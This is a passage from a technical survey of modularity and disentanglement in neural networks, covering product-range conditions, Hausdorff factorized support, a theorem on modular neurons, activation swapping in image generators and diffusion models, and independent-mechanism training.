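The range can also reveal latent factors that blend several properties. Wang and Jordan take one factor that ranges over [1, 2] and another that ranges over [0, 2], with every combination possible, and replace them with their sum and difference. The sum can be 4 only if both factors are 2, so the difference must be 0. When the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The rectangle of possible values is tilted when plotted by sum and difference, so most values of the sum exclude some values of the difference. The argument only works for ranges with edges, because two Gaussian factors can take any pair of values, and so can their sum and difference.

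Even when the range has edges, checking that it is full is not enough to identify the right factors. Independence implies a product range, so the false solutions that passed the independence test also pass this one. For example, when Locatello and colleagues mix two uniform factors, the new pair fills the same square as the old one. Wang and Jordan's proof that the right factors are unique, up to their order and a rescaling of each, requires further conditions. One is that a new factor that depends on an old one must do so throughout the range, including at the edges. Locatello's mixture breaks this condition because, when one original factor is at its maximum, the new factor that corresponds to the sum stays at its own maximum for every value of the other original factor.

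*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* assumes that the factors have a product range, meaning that every combination of their values can occur, and that they change the data in perpendicular directions. It does not require the factors to be independent. In its example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre. In both descriptions, changing one number moves the ball perpendicular to the direction in which changing the other moves it. Only the distances along the sides have a product range, because near the corners the ball can be far from the centre at some angles but not at others. On a circular field, only the distance and angle from the centre would have a product range.

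Requiring a product range can also lead researchers to the wrong factors if the true factors do not have one. Height and foot length, for instance, might fill only a slanted band, since nobody tall has tiny feet. Height and "foot length relative to height" would then fill a rectangle, so a researcher who required a product range would choose this pair, even though its second factor mixes height and foot length. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, instead look for sudden jumps in the density of the data that occur at a fixed value of one factor, whatever the values of the others. A smooth, reversible mixing function can bend the boundaries where these jumps occur but cannot create or erase the jumps. If the boundaries form a suitable grid, researchers can use them to identify which cell each example belongs to, but not its exact position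 in the cell.

### Measuring the gaps from samples

Wang and Jordan, and independently Roth and colleagues, used the Hausdorff distance to measure violations of the requirement. This is the largest distance from any combination in the product range to the nearest combination that occurs. The distance is 0 for the often-together pictures. It is 1 for the never-together pictures, because the missing combination, (1, 1), is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

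Roth and colleagues calculate it for each pair of latent factors in a batch of codes and add up the results:

Σ_{i<j} max_{z ∈ Zᵢ × Zⱼ} min_{z′ ∈ Zᵢⱼ} ‖z − z′‖.

Here, Zᵢ is the set of values that factor i takes in the batch, Zᵢ × Zⱼ contains every pairing of those values with the values of factor j, and Zᵢⱼ contains only the pairings that occur in the batch. The method is called Hausdorff factorized support, or HFS.

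They use pairs because no realistic dataset could contain every combination of many factors. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion joint combinations, but only 4,500 combinations of two values. Pairs also worked better in training. On images with three correlated pairs of properties, the pairwise version reached a median disentanglement score of 48.0, while a version that sampled 800,000 combinations from the full product reached 40.9. But checking only pairs can miss a gap. In the earlier odd-or-even example, every pair of d, r and s takes all four combinations of odd and even, but the three are never all odd.

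The distance also shrinks when the codes shrink, and it is zero if every picture has the same code. Roth and colleagues prevent this by also training the network to reconstruct its input. Wang and Jordan rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1.

Wang and Jordan compared their measure with total correlation on four collections of simple images, using subsets in which the true properties had correlations above 0.8. They made entangled factors by adding a polynomial in all the properties to each property. They then counted how often each measure rated the true properties as less entangled than these mixtures. Their measure did so in 89% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the collection. Total correlation did so in 86% of cases on one collection but in only 7% to 16% on the other three, where someone who chose the more independent factors would usually have chosen the mixtures. The mixtures came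 from a formula, but a trained network may blend properties in ways that are harder to detect.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models that learned their factors from images. They made properties of the training images correlate, then measured disentanglement on images with uncorrelated properties. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when each latent factor helps to predict only one property. The table gives median scores.

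| Images | Method | No correlation | One correlated pair | One property correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes | β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 38.0 |
| 3D scenes | HFS | 78.3 | 77.8 | 46.2 |
| 3D scenes | β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| Flat shapes | β-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Flat shapes | HFS | 34.9 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Flat shapes | β-VAE with HFS | 49.9 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
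| Robot arm | β-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 11.8 |
| Robot arm | HFS | 32.8 | 28.4 | 16.1 |
| Robot arm | β-VAE with HFS | 32.8 | 28.4 | 16.1 |

HFS helped in every case. For the robot arm, the best setting of the combined method had β = 0, which removes the independence penalty. Many of the scores are still low, though, perhaps partly because of the training images. With the correlation that Roth and colleagues used for a single pair, the most mismatched values are e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as matching ones, so no dataset would contain them even though they are theoretically possible.

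HFS also helped under correlation shifts, where the properties are correlated differently in training and testing. Roth and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the true properties from the codes. Adding HFS made little difference when the shift was small, and more when it was large. It also helped more when labels were scarce. With uncorrelated training images, the relative gain in accuracy rose from 4% to 45% as they reduced the number of labelled examples.

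A smaller Hausdorff distance on the training data was associated with better disentanglement on the test data, though the relation weakened as the training correlations grew stronger. This is the most useful result for someone judging finished modules, because computing the distance requires no labels.

### Why a network might keep its neurons separate

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when training itself produces separate modules. In their model, a network encodes a list of sources s in a layer of neurons z and must then recover the sources exactly:

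z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0.

Among all networks that do this, they look for the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the data. The first term is the energy spent on activity, and the second is a cost for large weights. Biological neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and many artificial networks have similar constraints, since they replace negative activations with zero and carry a penalty on large weights. The network counts as modular if each neuron responds to at most one source.

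A neuron that mixes two sources has activity z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where the constant b must be large enough to keep z from going below zero. The alternative is two pure neurons, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. If the sources have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the sources themselves contribute the same amount to the average squared activity either way. Only the constants differ, so the mixed neuron is cheaper when

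b² < b₁² + b₂².

Suppose both sources range over [−1, 1] and both weights are 1. Each pure neuron needs a constant of 1, so separate coding has a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If the sources sometimes reach −1 together, their sum falls to −2, and the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2, for a penalty of 4. If the lowest sum in the data is only −1.2, the constant is 1.2 and the penalty is 1.44. How often the lowest sum occurs doesn't matter, because a single example forces the larger constant.

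In their proof, Dorrell and colleagues add a third, very faint neuron that carries the mixture, and slightly weaken the two pure neurons to compensate. They keep the pure neurons because the network could not recover both sources from one mixed neuron. The change reduces activity whenever the mixed constant is small enough. If the added neuron is also faint enough, the weight penalty barely changes, so the purely modular network is no longer optimal.

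The full theorem allows for correlated sources. Subtract each source's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is at least as close to zero as its maximum. The best network is modular if and only if, for every way of mixing two or more sources with weights w,

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

The minimum on the left is taken over the examples in the dataset. The condition does not depend on λ, the balance between activity and weights. Correlation still matters because the middle term contains the covariances. With both weights equal to 1, as in the example, the condition is b² + 2⟨s₁s₂⟩ > 2. When the lowest sum is −1.2, uncorrelated sources do not satisfy it, but a positive covariance above 0.28 would favour separate neurons over this particular mixture.

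The theorem also distinguishes between the two collections of pictures at the start of this section. In the never-together pictures, a pure duck neuron and a pure shadow neuron each have an average squared activity of 1/3, for a total of 2/3. A mixed neuron with activity 1 − D − S is active only when the picture contains neither, so its average squared activity is just 1/3, and the best network mixes the two properties. In the often-together pictures, the same mixture needs a constant of 2 to stay non-negative when both are present. Its average squared activity is then 1.8, compared with a total of 1 for the pure neurons. No other mixture does better than the pure pair, so the best network uses separate neurons for the more dependent properties.

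A geometric version of the theorem shows more clearly how much of the range can be missing. The matrix F has the squared minimum of each source on its diagonal and minus the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The best network is modular if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band stretched around the points would form. For uncorrelated sources on [−1, 1], the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If a straight cut removes the corner where the sum is below −1.2, the cut passes 1.2/√2 = 0.85 from the centre and crosses the circle, so the best network mixes the sources. A cut at −1.5 passes 1.06 from the centre and misses the circle, so the best network is modular even though some combinations of values never occur.

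The best network is therefore modular if every corner (every combination of the sources' extreme values) occurs, even if the middle of the range is empty. Dorrell and colleagues state this condition for pairs of sources, but their theorem requires the joint corners when there are three or more. The odd-or-even variables d, r and s have every pairwise corner, and three pure neurons for them have a loss of 1.5. A mixed neuron with activity 2 − d − r − s is active only when all three counts are even, and has a loss of 1. A pairwise check would miss this lower loss for the same reason it misses the gap in the variables' range.

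### Cutting corners and adding correlation

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the theorem on the linear networks it describes. They built two datasets that differed by a single point, chosen so that removing it exposed part of the ellipse. Removing the point changed the best network from modular to mixed. They then generated many datasets and measured the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest source. The inequalities predicted which networks would be modular, while the statistical dependence between the sources did not.

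Nonlinear networks required another way to measure modularity. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading, since a neuron that responds only to ducks also shares 0.28 bits with shadows in the often-together pictures. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measure the information a neuron has about one source once all the other sources are known:

I(z; sᵢ | other sources) = I(z; all sources) − I(z; other sources).

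They divide this by the uncertainty that remains about sᵢ once the other sources are known. For each neuron, they then calculate the largest share of its total that belongs to a single source. They average these shares over neurons and rescale the result so that 1 means perfectly modular. The pure duck neuron scores 1, but it would score 0.56 with ordinary mutual information.

In one task, a small network saw a 9 × 9 image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. The hidden neurons split into two groups, one for each answer, but only when the researchers imposed both non-negative activity and the energy penalties. They then changed the training data by removing examples from one corner of the range, removing examples along the diagonals, starting from the middle, or duplicating examples along a diagonal to create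 correlation.

Removing a single corner example did not break the separation, but removing more produced mixed neurons. Removing the diagonals caused much less mixing, even when it removed one example from each of the four corners. Correlation also caused less mixing than corner cuts that produced the same mutual information between the two answers. Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that encoded three numbers and in one that encoded realistic images with six varying properties. These results support the general trend, but the exact threshold applies only to the linear model.

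The contrast was even sharper in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track their position and the direction of a reward while moving through simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in the rest it could be anywhere. As the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, position and reward direction became more dependent, but separate neurons represented them until all the rooms were of this kind.

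The conditional measure needs a complete list of sources. In another simulation, the networks tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. When the researchers left one object out of the analysis, the neurons that encoded it appeared to mix the other two. Nobody has a complete list of sources for a language model, so someone studying one could easily make this mistake.

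### Rare combinations and other limits

The theorem assumes that the network reconstructs its sources perfectly, which real networks rarely do. Dorrell and colleagues tried a dataset with only the four corners of a square, one of which made up 1% of the examples. The network was modular when errors were penalized heavily, but when they lowered the penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner poorly and mixed the sources. In practice, a combination affects modularity only if it is common enough that reconstructing it poorly would noticeably increase the loss.

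The form of the energy cost matters less. The corner condition still guarantees separate neurons if the cost is activity raised to a power greater than 1, but if the cost is proportional to activity, mixed neurons may do equally well.

The theorem also assumes that the network receives the sources directly, or at least through perpendicular directions. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended it to inputs x = As, where A is any linear mixture that preserves all the sources. When two sources affect the input in overlapping directions, the weight cost favors encoding them in overlapping directions too. This can make the best network mix sources it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The ellipse then depends on A and on the balance λ between activity and weights, so the range and correlations of two sources are no longer enough to predict whether they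 will get separate neurons.

These results all describe what training should favour. In a finished network, we can only check which combinations appear in a record of its activity, and that record is always incomplete. A combination that occurs once in 1,000 pictures is absent from about 90% of batches of 100, and from 37% of records of 1,000. Thirty yes-or-no modules have more than a billion combinations, so almost all will be missing from any dataset. A stray activation can also hide a real gap, because the Hausdorff distance depends on the largest gap and a single point can fill it. Wang and Jordan suggest replacing the maximum and minimum with less extreme quantiles, which reduces the influence of stray points but also of rare combinations that are real.

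## Swapping a module's activity between two runs

An intervention can give one module the value it had on another input while the rest of the layer keeps its own values. This can create a combination of values that does not appear in the recorded activations. Besserve and colleagues based their account of modules on this kind of activation swap.

They made three objections to statistical independence. First, properties such as skin and hair colour are correlated in real data. Second, independence does not identify the right factors anyway. The third objection was practical. By 2018, researchers had tried independence-based methods mostly on artificial images, handwritten digits and CelebA, a tidy collection of celebrity faces. These methods also produced far worse images than the best generators, which nobody had trained for disentanglement. The third objection applies to the methods of the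 time, but it explains why the group wanted a test that works on a network that has already been trained.

### What counts as a valid swap

A generator computes a picture y = g(z) from latent factors z, drawn independently of each other. Cutting the network at a hidden layer splits it into a first part that turns z into activations v and a second part, g̃, that turns v into the picture. V is the joint range of the activations, and Y is the set of all pictures the generator can produce. E is a chosen group of channels in that layer, and R is the remaining channels.

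For an intervention that sets the channels in E to values h, the counterfactual mapping takes a picture in Y, finds the z that produced it, and runs the generator on that z again with the intervention in place:

y → g_do(E = h)(g⁻¹(y)).

This assumes that no two values of z give the same picture. The mapping is faithful if every result is still in Y, meaning that the generator could have produced it without any intervention. If a generator can only draw ducks that cast shadows, removing the shadow from a duck picture is not faithful.

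Besserve and colleagues then define disentanglement for transformations of the picture, such as darkening the hair. A transformation is extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent factor achieves it. It is intrinsically disentangled if changing only the channels in E achieves it, so that T(g̃(v)) = g̃(T′(v)) for every v in V, where T′ does not change R. The difference matters because the latent factors are independent by construction, so if one controls hair colour and another skin colour, the two colours will be independent in the generated faces. Hidden channels, however, can be correlated, because the same latent factors may feed several of them.

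Finally, a group E is modular if E and R have a product range.

Two propositions link these definitions. The first is that a counterfactual mapping is faithful if and only if it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E. This adds little to the definitions, since an intervention on E changes only E, and a disentangled transformation is already required to keep its results in Y. The proposition also guarantees that the mapping is faithful if h is a value that E can take and no latent factor feeds both E and R. The second proposition is that if E is modular, any transformation of E that stays within E's range is disentangled. Swaps always stay within this range, because E took the new value in another run.

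Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that a product range is also necessary for every swap to stay within the joint range. Their proof allows any set of coordinates to be swapped. Any combination of values that the coordinates can reach individually can be built by finding, for each coordinate, a run in which it has the desired value, and swapping these values in one at a time. If every swap stays within the joint range, the final combination must be in it too, so the range contains every such combination. A disc of radius r does not meet this condition, because swapping one coordinate between the points (r, 0) and (0, r) can give (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the centre.

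### From channels to modules

The definitions do not say which channels to group. Besserve and colleagues start with single channels and measure where in the picture each one matters. The influence map of a group E is

IM(E) = average over z₁ and z₂ of |y(z₁, with E from z₂) − y(z₁)|,

calculated separately for each pixel and then averaged over the colours. The absolute value prevents changes from cancelling. If a swap brightens a pixel by 0.4 for one pair of runs and darkens it by 0.4 for another, the plain average is zero, but the influence is 0.4.

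The researchers smooth each channel's map, then set the quarter of its pixels with the highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting maps form a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates S as a product WH, where neither W nor H has negative entries. The rows of H are template maps, and W contains the weight of each template in each channel's map. The researchers choose the number of templates and assign each channel to the template with the largest weight in its map.

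Suppose a picture has eight pixels, so each map marks two. Two channels mark pixels 1 and 2, and a third marks pixels 2 and 3. With two templates, the factorization recovers these two patterns and puts the first two channels in one module and the third in another. It can separate the patterns despite their overlap at pixel 2 because each also has a pixel of its own.

This procedure groups channels by where they act. Channels for hair colour and channels for hair length would have similar maps and probably end up in the same module, even if each could change without the other. Because of the threshold, weak and strong channels also get maps of the same size.

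### Faces, koalas and teddy bears

The first network was a β-VAE trained on CelebA. With three clusters, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. To check that the clusters were stable, Besserve and colleagues split the influence maps at random into three parts and clustered them twice, using two parts each time, so that one part was included both times. More than 90% of the maps in this shared part received the same label both times. With four clusters, the agreement dropped considerably. The templates from the two clusterings had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical. When they swapped the face module, the new face appeared under the old hair, with no visible seam.

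But stable clusters do not always match human concepts. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network classifies as real, three clusters again seemed best. One covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the picture, including hair and background.

A larger GAN called BEGAN produced sharper faces. Swapping channels in just one of its layers had little visible effect, so the researchers swapped channels from the same cluster in two successive layers. One module transferred the hair, a second transferred the nose, mouth and contour of the eyes, and a third transferred the eyelids and face shape.

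For BEGAN, they also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures using statistics of the features an image classifier detects in them. They used 10,000 pictures of each kind and scaled the distances so that the distance between generated pictures and real photographs was 1.

| Pictures | Distance from real photographs | Distance from ordinary generated pictures |
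|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated pictures | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first module | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, second module | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Hybrids, third module | 1.158 | 0.097 |

Besserve and colleagues conclude that swapping affects quality only mildly. The scores support this, but they are weaker evidence of modularity, because a swap that changed nothing would get a perfect score. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it can penalise a lost correlation even when every picture is plausible. For example, if dark hair usually goes with dark eyebrows, swapping hair between random faces produces more mismatched pairs, which may raise the FID even though such people exist. Nearly independent modules therefore get the best scores, although the account was meant to allow correlated ones.

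The most striking hybrids came from BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet's photographs of many kinds of object. Mixing a cock with an ostrich gave a similar bird against a new background. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear gave a teddy bear in a tree. Swapping a different module between the same two images gave a creature with the teddy bear's texture and the koala's colour.

The researchers judged these hybrids by eye and also showed them to image classifiers. In one part of the network, one module produced visibly worse hybrids, and a classifier was less certain about them. The classifier was also less certain about hybrids from a module that mixed the shapes of the two birds, so uncertainty does not distinguish a bad picture from a genuine mixture. In another test, four classifiers each labelled three randomly chosen hybrids that looked roughly like teddy bears in a koala's surroundings.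 They answered "koala" eight times and "teddy" four times. Besserve and colleagues take the disagreement to mean that some classifiers rely on the background, but the classifiers could also have disagreed because the hybrids were not clearly teddy bears.

BigGAN fits the theory less well than the other generators because each of its 12 blocks receives the latent factors and the class label directly, and a shortcut carries activity past the block. The definitions assume that the chosen variables together determine the image, but swapping activity in one layer doesn't change the information that travels by these other routes.

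The measurements therefore cover the stability of the clusters, the quality of the BEGAN hybrids and the classifiers' reactions. Judging whether a module represented hair, and whether a swap changed only the hair, still relied on visual inspection. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Besserve and colleagues claim only that modularity holds "to a certain degree".

### Correlated modules in the definition and in the proofs

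The definition allows correlated modules. Suppose a generator has two independent standard Gaussian latent factors, z₁ and z₂. One module computes a = z₁ and the other computes b = z₁ + z₂. The correlation between a and b is 0.71, so they share half a bit of information. Every pair of values can still occur, because z₂ can make up any difference between a and b. Both modules are therefore modular under the definition, although both depend on z₁.

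This example requires unbounded latent factors. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, then b is always within 1 of a, so the joint range covers only half of the product range, and a third of random swaps would produce a pair outside the joint range. Besserve and colleagues propose cutting off the rare extreme values of Gaussian factors so that their theory applies, but here that would also make the joint range smaller than the product range. With other kinds of sharing, the joint range fills the product range even when the factors are bounded. For example, let a = z₁ and b = z₂^(1 + z₁), with both factors uniform between 0 and 1. For every value of a, b can be anything from 0 to 1, but its average falls from 1/2 when a = 0 to 1/3 when a = 1.

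The proofs cover fewer cases than the definition. The first proposition's sufficient condition requires that no latent factor feed both groups of channels. The two groups are then functions of separate sets of independent factors, so they are statistically independent.

The same is true of the toy model that justifies the clustering method. It has K independent latent factors, and each module gets exactly one:

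Vₖ = σ(HₖZₖ), y = Σₖ WᵏVₖ,

where Hₖ and Wᵏ are tables of random weights and σ is an increasing function. Each module also affects at least one pixel that no other module affects. Besserve and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the groups Vₖ are modular and the factorization of their influence maps recovers them. But the modules in this model are independent. Modules that share a latent factor, which were the reason for giving up independence, are not covered by the recovery proof or by the sufficient condition.

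The trained networks don't meet the sufficient condition either. In the β-VAE, the first layer connects every latent factor to every channel, which could make an exact product range impossible. The β-VAE has 128 latent factors, and a single channel with a 16 × 16 map holds 256 numbers, so the activations in a hair module may be enough to determine all the latent factors. If they are, they also determine the activations in every other channel. Each value of the hair module then occurs with only one value of the rest, and practically every swap leaves the joint range. For an exact product range, each module would have to be completely insensitive to some of the variation in the latent factors.

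The hybrids still looked good, so the later layers must tolerate combinations slightly, or perhaps far, outside the joint range. We therefore learn more from the experiments about this tolerance than about whether the joint range is the product of the modules' individual ranges.

### Why a swap can mislead

An odd picture after a swap has at least two possible explanations. One is that the researcher drew the module boundaries in the wrong place. In the layer whose units hold d + s and d − s, a picture with four ducks and two shadows gives activations of 6 and 2, and one with no ducks and five shadows gives 5 and −5. If we treat each unit as a module and replace the first picture's 2 with the second's −5, the layer holds 6 and −5, which represents half a duck and five and a half shadows.

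The other explanation is that the modules were identified correctly, but the later layers were never trained on the combination. Suppose the duck and shadow tracks are unconnected, but every duck in the training pictures cast a shadow. Setting the shadow track to its value from an empty scene creates a duck without a shadow. Because this is new to the later layers, they might draw it correctly or smear the picture. A smear would not show that the two tracks depend on each other.

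A hybrid that describes a normal-looking picture can also mislead. If the second unit's value comes instead from a picture with one duck and three shadows, the layer holds 6 and −2, which means two ducks and four shadows. That picture is plausible, but neither count matches either original. The researcher therefore has to check both that the hybrid is plausible and that the intended property came from one original and everything else from the other.

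Even a swap with exactly the expected result may work for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues give an example with four units, whose output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On every natural input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the sign of y depends only on h₃ and h₄. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Replacing only h₂ in the first with its value from the second gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The output now has the second input's sign, so h₂ seems to determine the sign, although it never does so on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, but the example shows that a successful swap does not prove that the network normally uses the swapped unit in this way.

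A departure from the natural activations is called pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Other departures are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel the change completely. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. A change that cancels can be ignored in a claim that a layer's output is unaffected, but not in claims about individual weights. A departure that seems harmless on one input can also change the network's behaviour on another.

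One safeguard is to measure how far the swapped activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this safeguard in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts but could activate after an intervention. Switching these pathways off showed exactly which interventions had succeeded because of them.

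Each safeguard's score was how often it rated a success that needed a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", distance from the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. Its score did not exceed 0.62 on any task.

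A test applied later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Swapping modules creates this harder case, because each module keeps a natural value and only the combination is new. A refined version that also accounted for combinations helped in some models but not all.

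In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on later units being active outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring, though the check can miss unusual combinations. In one unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen kept the intervention away from the directions that normally carry the answer.

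### Swaps as a way to extrapolate

Besserve and colleagues don't regard every unfaithful swap as a failure. They point out that people can easily imagine an elephant in a china shop, and that a generator that could do the same would be more useful than one limited to familiar scenes. In a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (2020), Besserve, Sun and colleagues used the swap method to find the channels that control hair in a face generator, then altered the weights that turn these channels into colours. The faces then had fluorescent hair, which is very rare in the training photographs, but the haircuts kept their shape.

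Such results depend on how the later layers combine the modules. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, found a class of generators for which new combinations are guaranteed to work. In an additive decoder, the picture is a sum of parts, and each part depends on its own block of latent factors:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

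A decoder might be trained on pictures of two balls, each high or low, that never show both balls high. It would still see each ball high while the other is low, so it would learn f₁(high) and f₂(high), whose sum is the correct picture of two high balls.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that an additive decoder that reconstructs its training images perfectly also recovers the correct blocks of factors, up to the order of the blocks and a relabelling of the values within each. The factors can be dependent and their joint range can have almost any connected shape, but each factor must affect the pixels in a sufficiently nonlinear way. These results cover correlated modules, unlike the proofs of Besserve and colleagues. However, they apply only to additive decoders and don't provide a way to find modules in an existing network.

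In an experiment by Lachapelle and colleagues, two balls moved up and down but never appeared in the upper half of the picture together. The researchers measured how well the learned factors followed the balls' true heights, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match in rank order. Over ten runs, additive decoders averaged 91.5 on familiar combinations of heights and 89.5 on new ones. Ordinary decoders reconstructed the training images well, but they averaged 70.6 and 73.7 and could not generate pictures with both balls in the upper half.

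The toy model of Besserve and colleagues is also additive, since its picture is a sum over modules. Swaps in it would therefore combine the parts correctly even if the latent factors were dependent and some combinations never occurred. The networks in their experiments apply several nonlinear layers after the swap, so they have no such guarantee. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that finding the right factors is not enough for extrapolation, because an unrestricted decoder can output anything for combinations absent from its training data. Additive decoders, however, cannot draw one object hiding part of another, and some new combinations may not make sense in the world the pictures show.

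*Structure by Architecture* (2020) generates new images by recombining segments of latent codes, as a swap does, and states that their quality will fall if the segments are strongly correlated. Making the segments independent therefore becomes an implicit goal, even though swapping was supposed to relax that requirement.

Allowing extrapolation also weakens faithfulness as a test. If a picture outside Y can count as a success, someone has to decide which new pictures are sensible and which are artefacts, and the definition doesn't specify how. This is easy for a teddy bear in a tree, but in scientific or medical images it might be much harder to tell a new possibility from an error.

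### Later work on image generators

Researchers have applied the swap to different kinds of activity. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) intervened on latent factors to study how a trained decoder relates them, partly because existing disentanglement scores may rely on spurious correlations. Most recent work concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes activation swapping as a common way to find out what different layers do in these models. Earlier studies it reviews found that the layers that take in the prompt supply much of the content, while the layers that relate parts of the image to each other have more to do with the layout.

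A group of channels is often too large a unit to swap. *ActErase* (2026) reports that swapping whole feature maps in diffusion models often disrupts unrelated content and makes the image worse. Its method uses a mask to swap only the activations related to the target concept.

*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a mask helps. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise but different prompts, and moved the channels with the largest average activations from one run to the other, in the middle layers and at every step. They tested 3,515 pairs of prompts on five modern diffusion models. In the masked version, they moved these channels only at positions where the activations indicated the main subject. They used an image-recognition network to score each hybrid picture's similarity to both originals, and multiplied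 the two scores so that a hybrid had to resemble both to do well. For comparison, they had a language model merge the two prompts into one and generated a picture from the merged prompt.

| Diffusion model | Channels only | Channels with mask | One merged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 3.0 | 20.1 | 15.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.3 | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 3.3 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
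| SANA1.5 | 5.3 | 17.0 | 18.0 |

Without a mask, the hybrids were almost copies of the picture that supplied the channels. In FLUX.1-schnell, they scored 96.3 out of 100 for similarity to that picture and 3.1 for similarity to the receiving picture. With the mask, the scores were 42.4 and 47.5. Part of the difference may come from moving too many channels, since Turri and colleagues used the same number in both versions and found that moving fewer keeps the result closer to the receiving picture. Still, the masked hybrids show that a swap can combine two pictures in modern generators. Turri and colleagues measured this effect, whereas the BigGAN experiments relied mostly on visual judgement.

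Turri and colleagues chose channels by their size rather than by clustering influence maps, so this is not a direct replication. Their channels also carry much of the content of the whole picture, so they are not a module for one property. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to single properties. It describes a system that answers questions about a diffusion model's activations in words, which can be used to score the model's components for attributes such as wetness or colour saturation. Swapping 4 to 32 of the highest-scoring components moved the picture towards the one that supplied them. The researchers included randomly chosen components as a baseline, a control that the original hybrids lacked.

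## Testing whether learned transformations can be changed one at a time

Swapping activations replaces the values a module produces on one input but does not change the weights that compute them. Editing a network requires changing those weights, so the candidate modules in this section are transformations, each defined by a piece of the weights.

The principle of independent mechanisms requires that each transformation can be replaced separately and that the transformations share no tuning. Statistical independence doesn't apply directly to transformations, because the weights are the same for every picture once training has fixed them. A constant has zero entropy and shares zero bits with anything, so two weight matrices would count as statistically independent even if one were a copy of the other.

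Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, give a formula for shared tuning, based on the earlier idea that a joint description of independent mechanisms saves nothing. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, the algorithmic mutual information of two mechanisms is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

It is zero, up to a constant, for independent mechanisms. No procedure can compute K in general, so researchers need indirect tests.

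### Experts that compete for pictures

Parascandolo and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce independent transformations. They took half of a collection of handwritten digits and altered each digit with one of ten transformations, chosen at random: shifts by 4 pixels in eight directions, inverted contrast and added noise. They then trained ten small networks, called experts, to undo the changes. The training used only the altered digits and a separate set of clean ones, without labels for the transformations or pairs showing the same digit before and after.

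Every expert processes each altered digit x′. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell clean digits from the experts' outputs and gives each output a score c. Only the expert with the highest score learns from that digit, so together the experts maximise

E[maxⱼ c(Eⱼ(x′))],

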